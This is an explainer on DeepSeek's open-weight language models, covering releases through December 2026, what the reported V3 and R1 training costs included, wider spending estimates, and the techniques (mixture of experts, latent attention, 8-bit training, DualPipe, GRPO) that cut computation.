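# Open-weight frontier models and the falling cost of reaching the capability frontier: the case of DeepSeek

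## What are open-weight models, and why did DeepSeek change the debate?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Many of the best-known AI systems, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, are closed, meaning that their developers keep the parameters private and sell access over the internet. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, publishes its parameters. In January 2025 it released a model that it said performed as well as OpenAI's o1. A few weeks earlier, it had reported a strikingly low computing cost for the model on which the new one was built. Technology shares fell within days of the January release. Analysts and politicians began to argue about how much money it takes to build the most capable AI and whether governments can still control who has it.

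### How developers train and run a language model

DeepSeek's main products are large language models, which are neural networks that work on text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then computes which token is likely to come next, adds it to the text and repeats. Its predictions depend on the input and on a set of numbers called weights or parameters. According to DeepSeek's plain-language account of its methods, such models have billions to trillions of parameters.

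A model's weights are a set of files. The files for V4-Pro, DeepSeek's largest model, take up 865 gigabytes, and those for the smaller V4-Flash take up 160 gigabytes, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *DeepSeek V4* (2026). The V4-Flash files would fit on a cheap external drive, but running the model at a useful speed takes much more expensive hardware.

Training sets the weights in two stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network trillions of tokens of text and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve its predictions. Most of the model's general knowledge comes from this stage. Post-training ("optimization training" in DeepSeek's document) uses much smaller sets of questions and answers, including safety examples, to turn the text predictor into an assistant. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which a program or another model scores the model's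 answers and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

A reasoning model has learned in post-training to write out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1 was the first widely known example, and DeepSeek's R1 was an early rival. Using any finished model, reasoning or not, is called inference. Unlike training, which happens before release, inference happens every time someone asks the model a question.

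Researchers measure the computation behind a model in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. Developers more often count GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, so 1,000 chips running for a day add up to 24,000 GPU-hours. The number of FLOP performed in a GPU-hour depends on the chip and on how well the software keeps it busy.

A further distinction matters for DeepSeek in particular. Its models store many more parameters than they use on any one token, because they have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. The parameters in use are the active parameters. When DeepSeek announced its V3 model in December 2024, it gave the total as 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and the training text as 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb turns these numbers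 into an estimate of training compute:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For V3, this gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If V3 used every parameter for every token, the same formula would give about 18 times as much.

### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

The developer of a closed model runs the system and keeps controls over its use. Anyone who downloads the weights of an open-weight model can run it outside the developer's systems, a difference that Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains. They can also train it further and change its behaviour.

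DeepSeek's models are more accurately described as open-weight than open-source, the term that DeepSeek and much of the press use. Open-source software comes with the code a programmer needs to rebuild the program, and the equivalent for a language model would include the training data and the full training code. DeepSeek publishes the weights, the code for running them and a technical report on each model, but not the training data. Outsiders can therefore use and modify a DeepSeek model but cannot reproduce it from scratch.

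The licence determines what people may legally do with the files. DeepSeek has used the MIT licence, a short, permissive software licence, for nearly all its models since R1. ConductAtlas' *DeepSeek Model License* (2026), an entry in a tracker of company policies, lists commercial use, modification, distribution and private use as permitted. Users must keep the copyright and licence notice, but the licence doesn't list forbidden uses or require them to publish their changes. When it released R1, DeepSeek (2025) also invited others to train their own models on its outputs, a practice known as distillation.

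Besides DeepSeek, the main open-weight developers of 2026 are Moonshot (the Kimi models), Alibaba (Qwen), Z.ai (GLM) and Xiaomi (MiMo) in China; Mistral in France; and OpenAI, which publishes the gpt-oss models alongside its closed ones. Chinese laboratories were not the first to release open weights. According to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a study from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), many of them first built on Llama, the open-weight model of the American company Meta.

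A company also doesn't have to make the same choice for every model. Alibaba announced in August 2026 that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, then three months later offered a preview of Qwen4-Max by subscription only and gave no plan for releasing its weights, as the South Korean outlet OhmyNews reported in *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. In early December, Alibaba released the weights of a much smaller model of the same generation.

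### The capability frontier and three kinds of cost

The capability frontier is the highest capability that any model has shown by a given date. Because it moves, a claim to have reached it needs a date and a comparison. For example, in a commentary of the same month, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that R1 and a reasoning model from Moonshot competed with o1 across a range of benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). It also described o1 as significantly less powerful than its successor o3, which OpenAI had already announced. R1 had therefore matched a very recent model, but probably not the best one in existence.

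Claims about cost need the same care, since the word can refer to at least three different sums.

One kind of cost is that of training a single model, which is roughly the number of GPU-hours multiplied by the hourly price of a GPU. DeepSeek calculated the $5.576 million it reported for V3 this way.

Running a laboratory costs much more than the final training run. A developer also pays salaries, tries out ideas that fail, and buys or rents chips for experiments. DeepSeek raised about 150 billion yuan (more than $20 billion) in 2026, and the largest share will reportedly go into its own gigawatt-scale data centre, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*. This money is for future spending, so it isn't directly comparable with the V3 figure, but it is thousands of times larger.

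Answering each query also costs money. Developers charge per million tokens, with separate rates for the text a user sends and the text the model produces. At the rates DeepSeek set for V3 from February 2025 ($0.27 for input and $1.10 for output), a 1,000-token question with an answer of the same length cost about a seventh of a US cent. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for R1's output, so an answer that required 10,000 tokens of reasoning cost about two cents. Reasoning models thus move part of the expense from training to use.

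For the same reason, a low price per token does not guarantee a cheap answer. Artificial Analysis, a research firm in San Francisco, therefore estimates the average cost of completing a benchmark test. Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek's new AI model is the cheapest of well-known models to run* (2026) reports the firm's estimates as 3 cents for DeepSeek's V4-Flash, 86 cents for Moonshot's Kimi K3, $1.86 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $3.15 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. V4-Flash was also the weakest of the four, scoring 50 out of 100 on the firm's index, against 57 for Kimi K3 and at least 59 for the two American models. These figures are prices to the customer and do not show what the developer spends on each answer.

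### DeepSeek from 2023 to December 2026

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade. Liang Wenfeng co-founded the fund in 2015. By 2021 he was buying many Nvidia chips for an AI project, and he reportedly obtained 10,000 of its A100 chips before the United States restricted their sale to China. High-Flyer announced a laboratory for artificial general intelligence in April 2023 and spun it off as DeepSeek that July, with Liang as chief executive.

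High-Flyer's money gave the new company unusual freedom. Venture capital firms had been reluctant to invest because they saw little chance of a quick return, and in 2024 DeepSeek said it was concentrating on research and had no immediate plans to commercialise its work. But it took its first outside investment in mid-2026 and is now preparing to sell shares to the public. Its second funding round, of about 100 billion yuan, was one of the largest in China's history, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek drops enhanced coding agent with aim to rival Anthropic* (2026).

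Its first models appeared in November 2023. The table lists the main releases since then.

| Model | Release | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| V2 | May 2024 | Mixture-of-experts design with a more compact memory for long texts |
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | Reasoning model built on V3; weights under the MIT licence |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | One model that answers with or without written-out reasoning |
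| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | Cheaper handling of long texts, after an experimental version in September |
| V4 preview | 24 April 2026 | V4-Pro (1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion active) and V4-Flash (284 billion, 13 billion active); up to one million tokens of context |
| V4 full release | 31 July 2026 (Flash), 13 August 2026 (Pro) | Final versions of both models |
| V4.1-Flash | 10 September 2026 | 552 billion parameters, new architecture, image input |
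| V4.1-Flash-1017 | 17 October 2026 | Further training on coding |

DeepSeek (2026) claimed that its V4 preview offered performance "rivaling the world's top closed-source models", but acknowledged that V4-Pro trailed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in world knowledge. Franzen reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (2026) that early third-party evidence pointed to good performance for the price but did not show a clear lead in capability. DeepSeek advertised the October update as faster and less wordy, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026). Shorter outputs also make each answer cheaper.

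TechNode reported in *DeepSeek V5 identifiers surface in official Harness code repository* (2026) that three model names beginning with V5, the next generation, appeared in DeepSeek's public code in October. The company's own list of releases, whose latest entry is dated 13 November, does not include a V5.

Most recently, on 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published conditions for releasing future weights. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company will compare each new model with existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model in an area, DeepSeek can publish it after the usual safety evaluation. If it equals or beats that model, publication requires more analysis, mitigation and the approval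 of an internal ethics committee (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). If it reaches the global frontier, DeepSeek will publish the weights only with documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin. The company says it remains committed to open weights, and it has not withdrawn any existing model.

### The reaction of January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. On 27 January, the share price of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell by more than a sixth. By then, DeepSeek's chatbot had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. V3 and its reported computing cost had been public for a month without a similar reaction. R1 added performance close to that of a leading American reasoning model, and anyone could try it for free or download it.

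Some people in Washington compared DeepSeek's releases to Sputnik. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, told Congress in 2025 that the releases challenged the assumption of lasting American leadership in AI, and that the United States risked falling behind "as in 1957".

Two inferences spread quickly. Investors drew the first, that reaching the frontier had become cheap. If a small Chinese company could match o1 after a training run costing a few million dollars, then American companies were overspending on chips and Nvidia would sell fewer of them. This assumes that the V3 figure is comparable with American companies' spending, which covers whole laboratories and the running of services for very large numbers of users. It also assumes that cheaper training reduces total spending. London Politica's *DeepSeek Enters the Fray*, a short commentary, suggested that cheaper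 training could instead raise overall costs. DeepSeek's own plans for a vast data centre fit that suggestion better than the investors' first reaction, although one company's plans cannot settle the matter.

The second inference was that restrictions had failed, since R1 appeared even though the United States had barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, partly to slow the development of such models. But High-Flyer had reportedly bought thousands of chips before the rules took effect. If so, R1 is little evidence of what the rules do once such stocks run out or age. And if scarcity forced DeepSeek to economise, as London Politica argued, the controls were having an effect, even if it was partly one that Washington did not want.

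Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea blocked the DeepSeek app or banned it from government devices, and NASA and the US Navy told staff not to use it, according to *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, a commentary from CSIS, a Washington research institute. They were worried about how the app handled data. Banning the app doesn't stop anyone from downloading R1 itself, and a copy running on someone's own computers sends no data to DeepSeek.

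## What did DeepSeek's $5.6 million training bill cover?

The $5.6 million covered the computing time for the final training run of V3, priced as if DeepSeek had rented the chips. It excluded the research before that run, staff and the purchase of a cluster. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) shows the calculation in a table in its introduction.

### How DeepSeek arrived at the figure

DeepSeek counted the GPU-hours in each stage of training and multiplied them by $2, the hourly rental price it assumed for an Nvidia H800. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for the Chinese market.

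| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Context extension is further training on longer texts. It raised the amount of text V3 can handle at once, first to 32,000 tokens and then to 128,000. Post-training cost $10,000 by this method.

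The GPU-hour total is consistent with the other details DeepSeek published. The company trained V3 on 2,048 H800 GPUs and needed 180,000 GPU-hours for each trillion tokens, which is 3.7 days on the full cluster. At that pace, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, and DeepSeek reported that pre-training took less than two months. It also reported that it never had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model and repeat part of the run, so the total includes little wasted work.

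The dollar amount is less certain than the number of GPU hours because it is based on an assumed price of $2 per GPU hour. At $3, the same run would cost $8.4 million.

DeepSeek did not present the sum as the cost of developing V3, and said directly after the total that it excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one component of a model and retrain it to see how much that component contributes.

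### Are the GPU-hours believable?

Outsiders cannot inspect DeepSeek's computing records, but they can work out whether 2.664 million GPU-hours would have been enough. The rule of thumb used earlier, 6 × active parameters × tokens, gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3's training compute. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP, and calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP.

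Pre-training lasted 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 9.6 billion GPU-seconds. Dividing the computation by this time gives the average speed of each chip:

3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP ÷ 9.6 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 340 teraFLOP per second

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 990 teraFLOP (trillion FLOP) per second in 16-bit arithmetic and about twice that in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the H800 has the same computing power but slower links to other chips. DeepSeek's chips therefore needed to reach about a third of their 16-bit rating, or a sixth of their 8-bit rating. Both ratings are relevant because DeepSeek used a mixture of precisions.

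For comparison, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, took 30.8 million GPU-hours to train. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, cites this figure in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens, and it uses all 405 billion parameters for every token. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Divided over the GPU-hours, that is again about 340 teraFLOP per second for each chip.

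V3 took about a twelfth of the GPU-hours that Meta's model did because it needed about a twelfth of the computation, and nearly all of that difference comes from V3 having 37 billion active parameters instead of 405 billion. DeepSeek's claim therefore doesn't require its chips to have run faster than Meta's. The harder engineering problem was getting strong performance from so few active parameters.

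This check shows only that the published numbers are consistent with one another. Anyone who downloads the files can verify the parameter counts, but DeepSeek is the only source for the number of tokens and hours.

The formula is also approximate. It omits most of the computation for attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones. That computation grows with the length of the text. The formula also counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, and it covers only a single pass through the training text, excluding post-training, repeated stretches and earlier experiments.

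### What did R1 cost?

DeepSeek published no training cost for R1 when it released the model in January 2025. The first estimate appeared that September in a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in *Nature*, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*.

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists the GPU time used to develop R1. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. Training R1 took about 80 hours on the same chips, and preparing training data took 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is about 147,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

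The roughly $300,000 reported for R1 is the cost of turning an existing model into a reasoning model. DeepSeek started from V3's base model, the version that comes out of pre-training, so a company starting from nothing would have to pay for the base model too. Together the two cost about $5.9 million. The subheading of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gives only the $300,000 for R1, while the article adds the roughly $6 million for the base model.

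V3 also depended on R1. During V3's post-training, DeepSeek used an R1-series model to teach it to reason, and the $10,000 for that stage does not include the cost of developing that model. DeepSeek then reused some of V3's post-training data for R1 and had V3 judge some of the answers. This makes it hard to say what either finished model cost on its own.

Before DeepSeek published the R1 figure, Patel and colleagues took its absence as a sign that R1 had needed a great deal of computing, and that disclosure would reveal more chips than DeepSeek wanted to admit. The later numbers don't support this for the final runs, which used 512 chips for less than two weeks and about 5% as many GPU-hours as V3. They don't show how much DeepSeek spent on failed attempts. Publication in *Nature* doesn't settle the matter either, because peer reviewers don't audit a company's computing records.

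### What the bill leaves out

Experiments are probably the largest use of computing time that the bill left out. Laboratories test ideas on small models first so that they rarely waste a full-sized run. Lambert describes thousands of such tests, on models of perhaps 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, and estimates that V3's pre-training experiments took two to four times the computing that DeepSeek reported. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would be roughly another $11–22 million. He based the estimate on common practice, without access to DeepSeek's records. His own team made about 1,000 fine-tuned versions of a model called Tülu 3 before the final one, and a bill like DeepSeek's would include only that final version.

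The bill leaves out staff costs too. Lambert counted 139 technical authors on the V3 paper and thought their pay could easily exceed $10 million a year. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's workforce at about 150 and repeated a claim that it offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million. They also reported that one V3 technique, a more compact memory for long texts, took a team several months to develop. DeepSeek also gave no cost for collecting and cleaning the 14.8 trillion tokens of training text.

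The V3 bill leaves out only part of the hardware cost. A rental price normally covers electricity, upkeep and part of what the owner paid for the chip, so the bill includes some hardware cost for the hours of the run. It does not include hours when the chips stood idle or did other work, or the money needed upfront to buy them. At Lambert's price of $30,000 for an H100, a cluster of 2,048 chips costs about $61 million, 11 times the V3 bill. DeepSeek could reuse the cluster after V3, but a newcomer without one would have to buy it or find someone willing to rent out 2,048 connected chips for two months.

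### How much did DeepSeek spend altogether?

The best-known estimate comes from SemiAnalysis. In January 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They put the total cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. They were most confident that DeepSeek had invested over $500 million in GPUs during its history.

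SemiAnalysis does not show how it counted DeepSeek's chips, and instead refers readers to its own model of chip supply, which it sells. Its $1.6 billion server estimate works out to $32,000 for each of 50,000 chips, close to the market price of one H100, so if DeepSeek had half as many chips, the estimate would fall by about half. DeepSeek also shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, which used them for trading, so the $1.6 billion includes more than the cost of V3 or of DeepSeek's research.

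Lambert estimated that a year of operations at DeepSeek cost closer to $500 million than to the widely quoted $5.5 million, with computing alone in the hundreds of millions. He acknowledged that he did not know whether DeepSeek owned or rented its chips and that he knew little about business costs in China. He cited estimates that DeepSeek had the equivalent of 20,000 to 50,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. The upper figure came from Patel of SemiAnalysis, so Lambert's cost estimate does not independently confirm that firm's.

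It is very uncertain how many hundreds of millions of dollars DeepSeek had spent by early 2025. But neither source supports the idea that the company ran on a few million, and DeepSeek never claimed that it did. Lambert called it "deceptive" to price a model by its final training run, then added a note to his article saying that DeepSeek had itself stated what its figure excluded. He still considered the GPU-hours a useful measure of how efficiently DeepSeek trained.

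He also expected that it would be a few years before other laboratories could train a model as good as V3 for about $5.5 million. Without DeepSeek's training data and full code, they would first have to hire expensive specialists to solve the same problems.

### Comparing like with like

A fair comparison is between the costs of final training runs. At $2 per GPU-hour, Llama 3.1 405B's 30.8 million GPU-hours would cost $61.6 million, about 11 times V3's bill. This is the most reliable comparison available, because both developers published their hours. It also favours DeepSeek, because Meta chose a design that uses every parameter for every token.

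There is much less evidence on closed models. Patel and colleagues put the training cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released six months before V3, in the tens of millions of dollars, but gave no calculation. If that means $20 million to $90 million, V3's run was between 4 and 16 times cheaper. Some of the difference would come from V3's later release, since later developers can usually reach the same performance with less computing.

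Reports on DeepSeek often compare the $5.6 million with a larger figure. CTV News, for example, cited a 2023 statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that "foundational model training" had cost much more than $100 million. He was referring to an earlier generation of models, and it is unclear whether he meant one training run or a whole programme.

Comparing entire companies gives a gap of similar size. Lambert compared his estimate of about $500 million a year for DeepSeek with the annual AI spending of American technology companies, which was approaching or passing $10 billion, or about 20 times as much. Even this exaggerates the difference in research costs, because the American companies also built data centres to serve far more users. Dividing $10 billion by V3's $5.6 million gives a ratio of nearly 1,800, but almost all of that comes from comparing a single training run with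 a large company's AI spending for a whole year. On the available evidence, DeepSeek was cheaper by roughly a factor of ten.

### What is known about V4 and V4.1

DeepSeek has been less open about the training costs of its newer models. Its technical report on V4 describes the architecture and training in detail but omits the GPU-hours, number of training chips and cost. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives no training cost in its abstract or introduction, where the V3 report had included one.

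The published parameters and token counts still allow an estimate of computation.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
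| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The entry for V4.1-Flash assumes 16 billion parameters per token. The model uses that many when it writes an answer, but only 8 billion when it reads a prompt. Training requires a prediction at every position in the text, so the larger number is probably the right one. Using 8 billion would halve the estimate.

V4-Pro needed about three times as much pre-training computation as V3 and about a quarter as much as Llama 3.1 405B. If DeepSeek had trained it on H800s at the same speed and price as V3, the run would have cost about $16 million. This figure can't be treated as an estimate of what DeepSeek paid, because the company has not named the chips it used for training.

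The formula may also miss more of the work for V4 than it did for V3, because V4's training ran less smoothly. DeepSeek reported sudden jumps in the model's error, which forced it to repeat short stretches of training. Its remedy slowed training by about 20% while active, though DeepSeek described the overall slowdown as negligible.

Post-training had also become much more elaborate. DeepSeek trained specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then used more than ten of them as teachers for one final model. It also built a system that runs hundreds of thousands of isolated software environments at once, to train and test models on practical tasks. The estimates above exclude all of this work, and DeepSeek has not published the figures needed to calculate its cost.

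## How did DeepSeek cut the computation its models need?

DeepSeek saved the most computation by using only a small part of the model for each token. Its other methods reduced the resources each operation needed, the time chips spent waiting for one another, or the memory that a long text takes up. Some of them lowered the cost of training, which the $5.6 million figure measured, and others mainly lowered the cost of running the finished model.

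### Mixture of experts

V3 is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers, which is updated by each of the model's 61 layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately.

In 58 of its 61 layers, V3 has 257 small feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one large one. One shared expert processes every token, and a router chooses 8 of the other 256 for each token. The router scores each expert from 0 to 1 by comparing the token's numbers with a list of numbers learned for that expert during training, then picks the eight with the highest scores. The layer adds up these eight experts' outputs, giving more weight to higher scores, and then adds the shared expert's output.

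The dimensions in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* show how much this saves. Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 × 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters. The experts in all 58 layers hold about 656 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters. A token uses only nine experts per layer, which comes to about 23 billion parameters. The remaining 14 billion active parameters are in attention and other parts that every token uses.

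This design saves computation but not memory. Whoever runs V3 has to keep all 671 billion parameters in memory, because the next token may need different experts. DeepSeek's own service used at least 32 H800 chips to read prompts and 320 to write answers. A system of that size is cheap per token only if enough people use it.

V3 doesn't seem to be weaker than models that use many more parameters. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3's base model scored 61.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 49.0 for Llama 3.1 405B. Llama did slightly better on a few tests, including one of factual recall (41.5 to 40.0). The two models were trained on different text, so the comparison can't show how much of the result is due to the mixture of experts.

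### Keeping the experts equally busy

A router can easily end up sending too many tokens to a few experts. An expert that receives many tokens early in training improves faster, so the router sends it even more, while experts that receive few tokens learn little. Imbalance also wastes hardware. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips, and if one chip has twice the average load, the others have to wait for it to finish.

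Developers usually deal with this by adding a penalty for imbalance to the error that training reduces. But a large penalty makes the model worse, because training then partly optimises for balance rather than good predictions. V3 instead mainly uses a bias term, an adjustable number for each expert that the router adds to the expert's score when ranking the experts.

If an expert with a score of 0.60 keeps receiving too many tokens, the training software lowers its bias by 0.001 after each step. After 20 steps, the router ranks the expert as if its score were 0.58, so an expert with a score of 0.59 can take its place. The software raises the bias by the same amount for experts that receive too few tokens. The bias affects only the ranking, and the layer still weights the experts' outputs by their original scores.

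DeepSeek compared this method with the usual penalty on two smaller models. On the larger one, which had 229 billion parameters, the method raised the score on grade-school mathematics problems from 70.7 to 74.5 and the score on a programming test from 40.2 to 46.3. It lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.3 to 67.2. The method improved most results without requiring more computation.

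The improvement probably comes from letting a single text, on mathematics for example, use some experts much more than others, and the bias term may be only one way to allow this. In a further experiment with 1-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek penalized uneven use of experts across a whole batch of texts instead of within each text. The error was 2.253, the same as with the bias method, compared with 2.258 for the per-text penalty.

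### Latent attention

Attention needs two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value. The key determines how relevant that token is to the current one, and the value contains the information to pass on. A model keeps these lists in memory, in the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. In long conversations, the cache can take up more memory than the chips have available.

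V3 has 128 attention heads, which make such comparisons in parallel, each using keys and values of 128 numbers. An ordinary transformer of this shape would cache 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 caches a compressed list instead and expands it when needed:

c = W_D h

k = W_K c and v = W_V c

Here h is the token's list of 7,168 numbers and c is the compressed list of 512. The learned matrix W_D compresses h into c, while W_K and W_V expand c into the keys k and values v for all 128 heads. V3 also caches a separate 64-number key that encodes the token's position, so the total is 576 numbers, about 57 times fewer than 32,768. For a text of 128,000 tokens, stored in 16-bit numbers, the cache for all 61 layers takes about 9 gigabytes instead of 512 gigabytes.

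However, many models already use a smaller cache than the ordinary transformer. The V4 technical report describes a common design in which the heads share eight sets of keys and values. Each key and each value contains 128 numbers, so this design caches 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, only about 3.6 times as many as V3.

DeepSeek reports that latent attention performs about as well as ordinary attention. Expanding the compressed lists takes some extra multiplication. The saving comes almost entirely when the model is in use, because during training the model processes all the tokens of a text at once and doesn't need such a cache.

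### Training with 8-bit numbers

Most developers at the time trained language models with 16-bit numbers. 8-bit numbers take up half the memory and double the H800's theoretical speed. But 8 bits can represent at most 256 different values, so every calculation involves more rounding.

Software normally scales a whole table of numbers so that the largest fits the 8-bit range, so one unusually large number can push many others towards zero and make the rounding worse. DeepSeek used a separate scaling factor for each group of 128 intermediate results and each 128 × 128 block of weights, so an extreme value affects only the numbers in its own group or block.

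The H800 also loses precision when it adds up the products of 8-bit numbers. In DeepSeek's test, which added 4,096 products at a time, errors reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's software therefore moves the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. V3 also keeps attention, the router and several other sensitive parts in 16-bit or 32-bit numbers.

To check the method, DeepSeek trained two smaller models on about 1 trillion tokens each, once with 8-bit arithmetic and once with 16-bit. The 8-bit versions' error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit versions' error, less than the normal variation between training runs. This is good evidence for models up to about the size of V2 (236 billion parameters). The evidence for V3 is that its single run was stable and produced a strong model.

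### Overlapping computation and communication

V3 was too large to train on one server, so DeepSeek split its layers into 16 successive stages on different groups of chips, and split the experts within each layer among eight servers. Chips therefore had to send each token to the chips that held its experts, which then had to send back the results. This communication took about as long as the computation, so the chips would have spent about half their time waiting if they had done one after the other.

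DeepSeek's DualPipe method has each chip work on two small batches of text at the same time during training. Each batch goes through a forward pass, which makes predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights. DualPipe pairs the forward pass of one batch with the backward pass of the other, so the chip can compute for one batch while it sends and receives data for the other.

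It also feeds batches into the pipeline from both ends, which reduces the time that stages wait for work to reach them. With p stages, the idle times are:

- common schedule: (p − 1)(F + B)
- DualPipe: (p/2 − 1)(P + B − 3W)

F and B are the times for a forward and a backward pass, P is the time for an overlapping pair of these passes, and W is the time for the part of the backward pass that calculates weight adjustments. Suppose that B is twice F, W equals F, and P equals F plus B. With 16 stages, the idle time then falls from 45F to 14F, or by about two-thirds.

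DualPipe requires the chips to hold two copies of the parameters, but each chip holds only a small share of the experts, which limits the extra memory needed. Communication between chips also occupies 20 of the H800's 132 processing units. The links between servers carry less than a third as much data per second as the links within them, so DeepSeek limits traffic by sending each token to experts on no more than four servers.

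DualPipe and 8-bit arithmetic reduce the GPU-hours needed to perform the operations, not the number of operations. Even so, V3's chips ran at about the same average speed as those that trained Llama 3.1 405B, for which Meta used 16-bit arithmetic. Heavy communication between experts over the H800's slower links most likely offset much of the gain from 8-bit arithmetic. If so, DeepSeek's engineering mattered mainly because it preserved the advantage of the mixture of experts.

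### Predicting two tokens at once

During training, V3 predicts the next two tokens rather than just one. A small extra module, with one layer of its own, predicts the second token from the main model's internal state. This gives the model more to learn from in each stretch of text, and DeepSeek suggests it may also teach the model to plan ahead.

DeepSeek tested multi-token prediction by adding the module to two models without changing the training text. On the larger model, which had 229 billion parameters, the programming score rose from 44.5 to 53.7 and the grade-school mathematics score from 72.3 to 74.0, while MMLU fell from 67.5 to 66.6. Both models predicted ordinary text about as well as before. The module adds some computation to training, so these results show a gain per token of text but not necessarily per GPU-hour.

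After training, users can discard the module or use it to generate text faster through speculative decoding. In this method, a small module drafts the next tokens and the main model checks them together, which is faster than generating them one by one. V4 kept V3's approach, but DeepSeek pre-trained V4.1-Flash without the module and trained a separate drafting module afterwards. DeepSeek evidently no longer considered predicting two tokens essential to training.

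### Reinforcement learning without a second model

DeepSeek turned V3's base model into R1 largely through reinforcement learning. Its method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), starts by having the model write several answers to the same question. A program can check many of them automatically. For mathematics, it compares the final answer with the correct one, and for programming, it runs the code on test cases. DeepSeek then calculates how much better or worse each answer is than the others in its group:

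advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) ÷ group's standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The full formula also limits the size of each update and penalises the model for moving too far from a reference version.

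The average matters because a raw score doesn't account for how hard the question was. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), estimates the expected score with a second neural network, called a value model or critic. The critic is usually as large as the model being trained, so the chips have to store, run and update two large networks. GRPO replaces the critic's estimate with the group average, which takes almost no computation to calculate.

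However, GRPO needs several answers to every question, and when all of them get the same score, the model learns nothing from that question. It also saves computation only during reinforcement learning. R1's final runs were a small part of the combined bill for the two models, so GRPO does little to explain why that bill was low. The saving matters more as developers devote a larger share of their computing to reinforcement learning.

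### Sparse attention in V3.2 and V4

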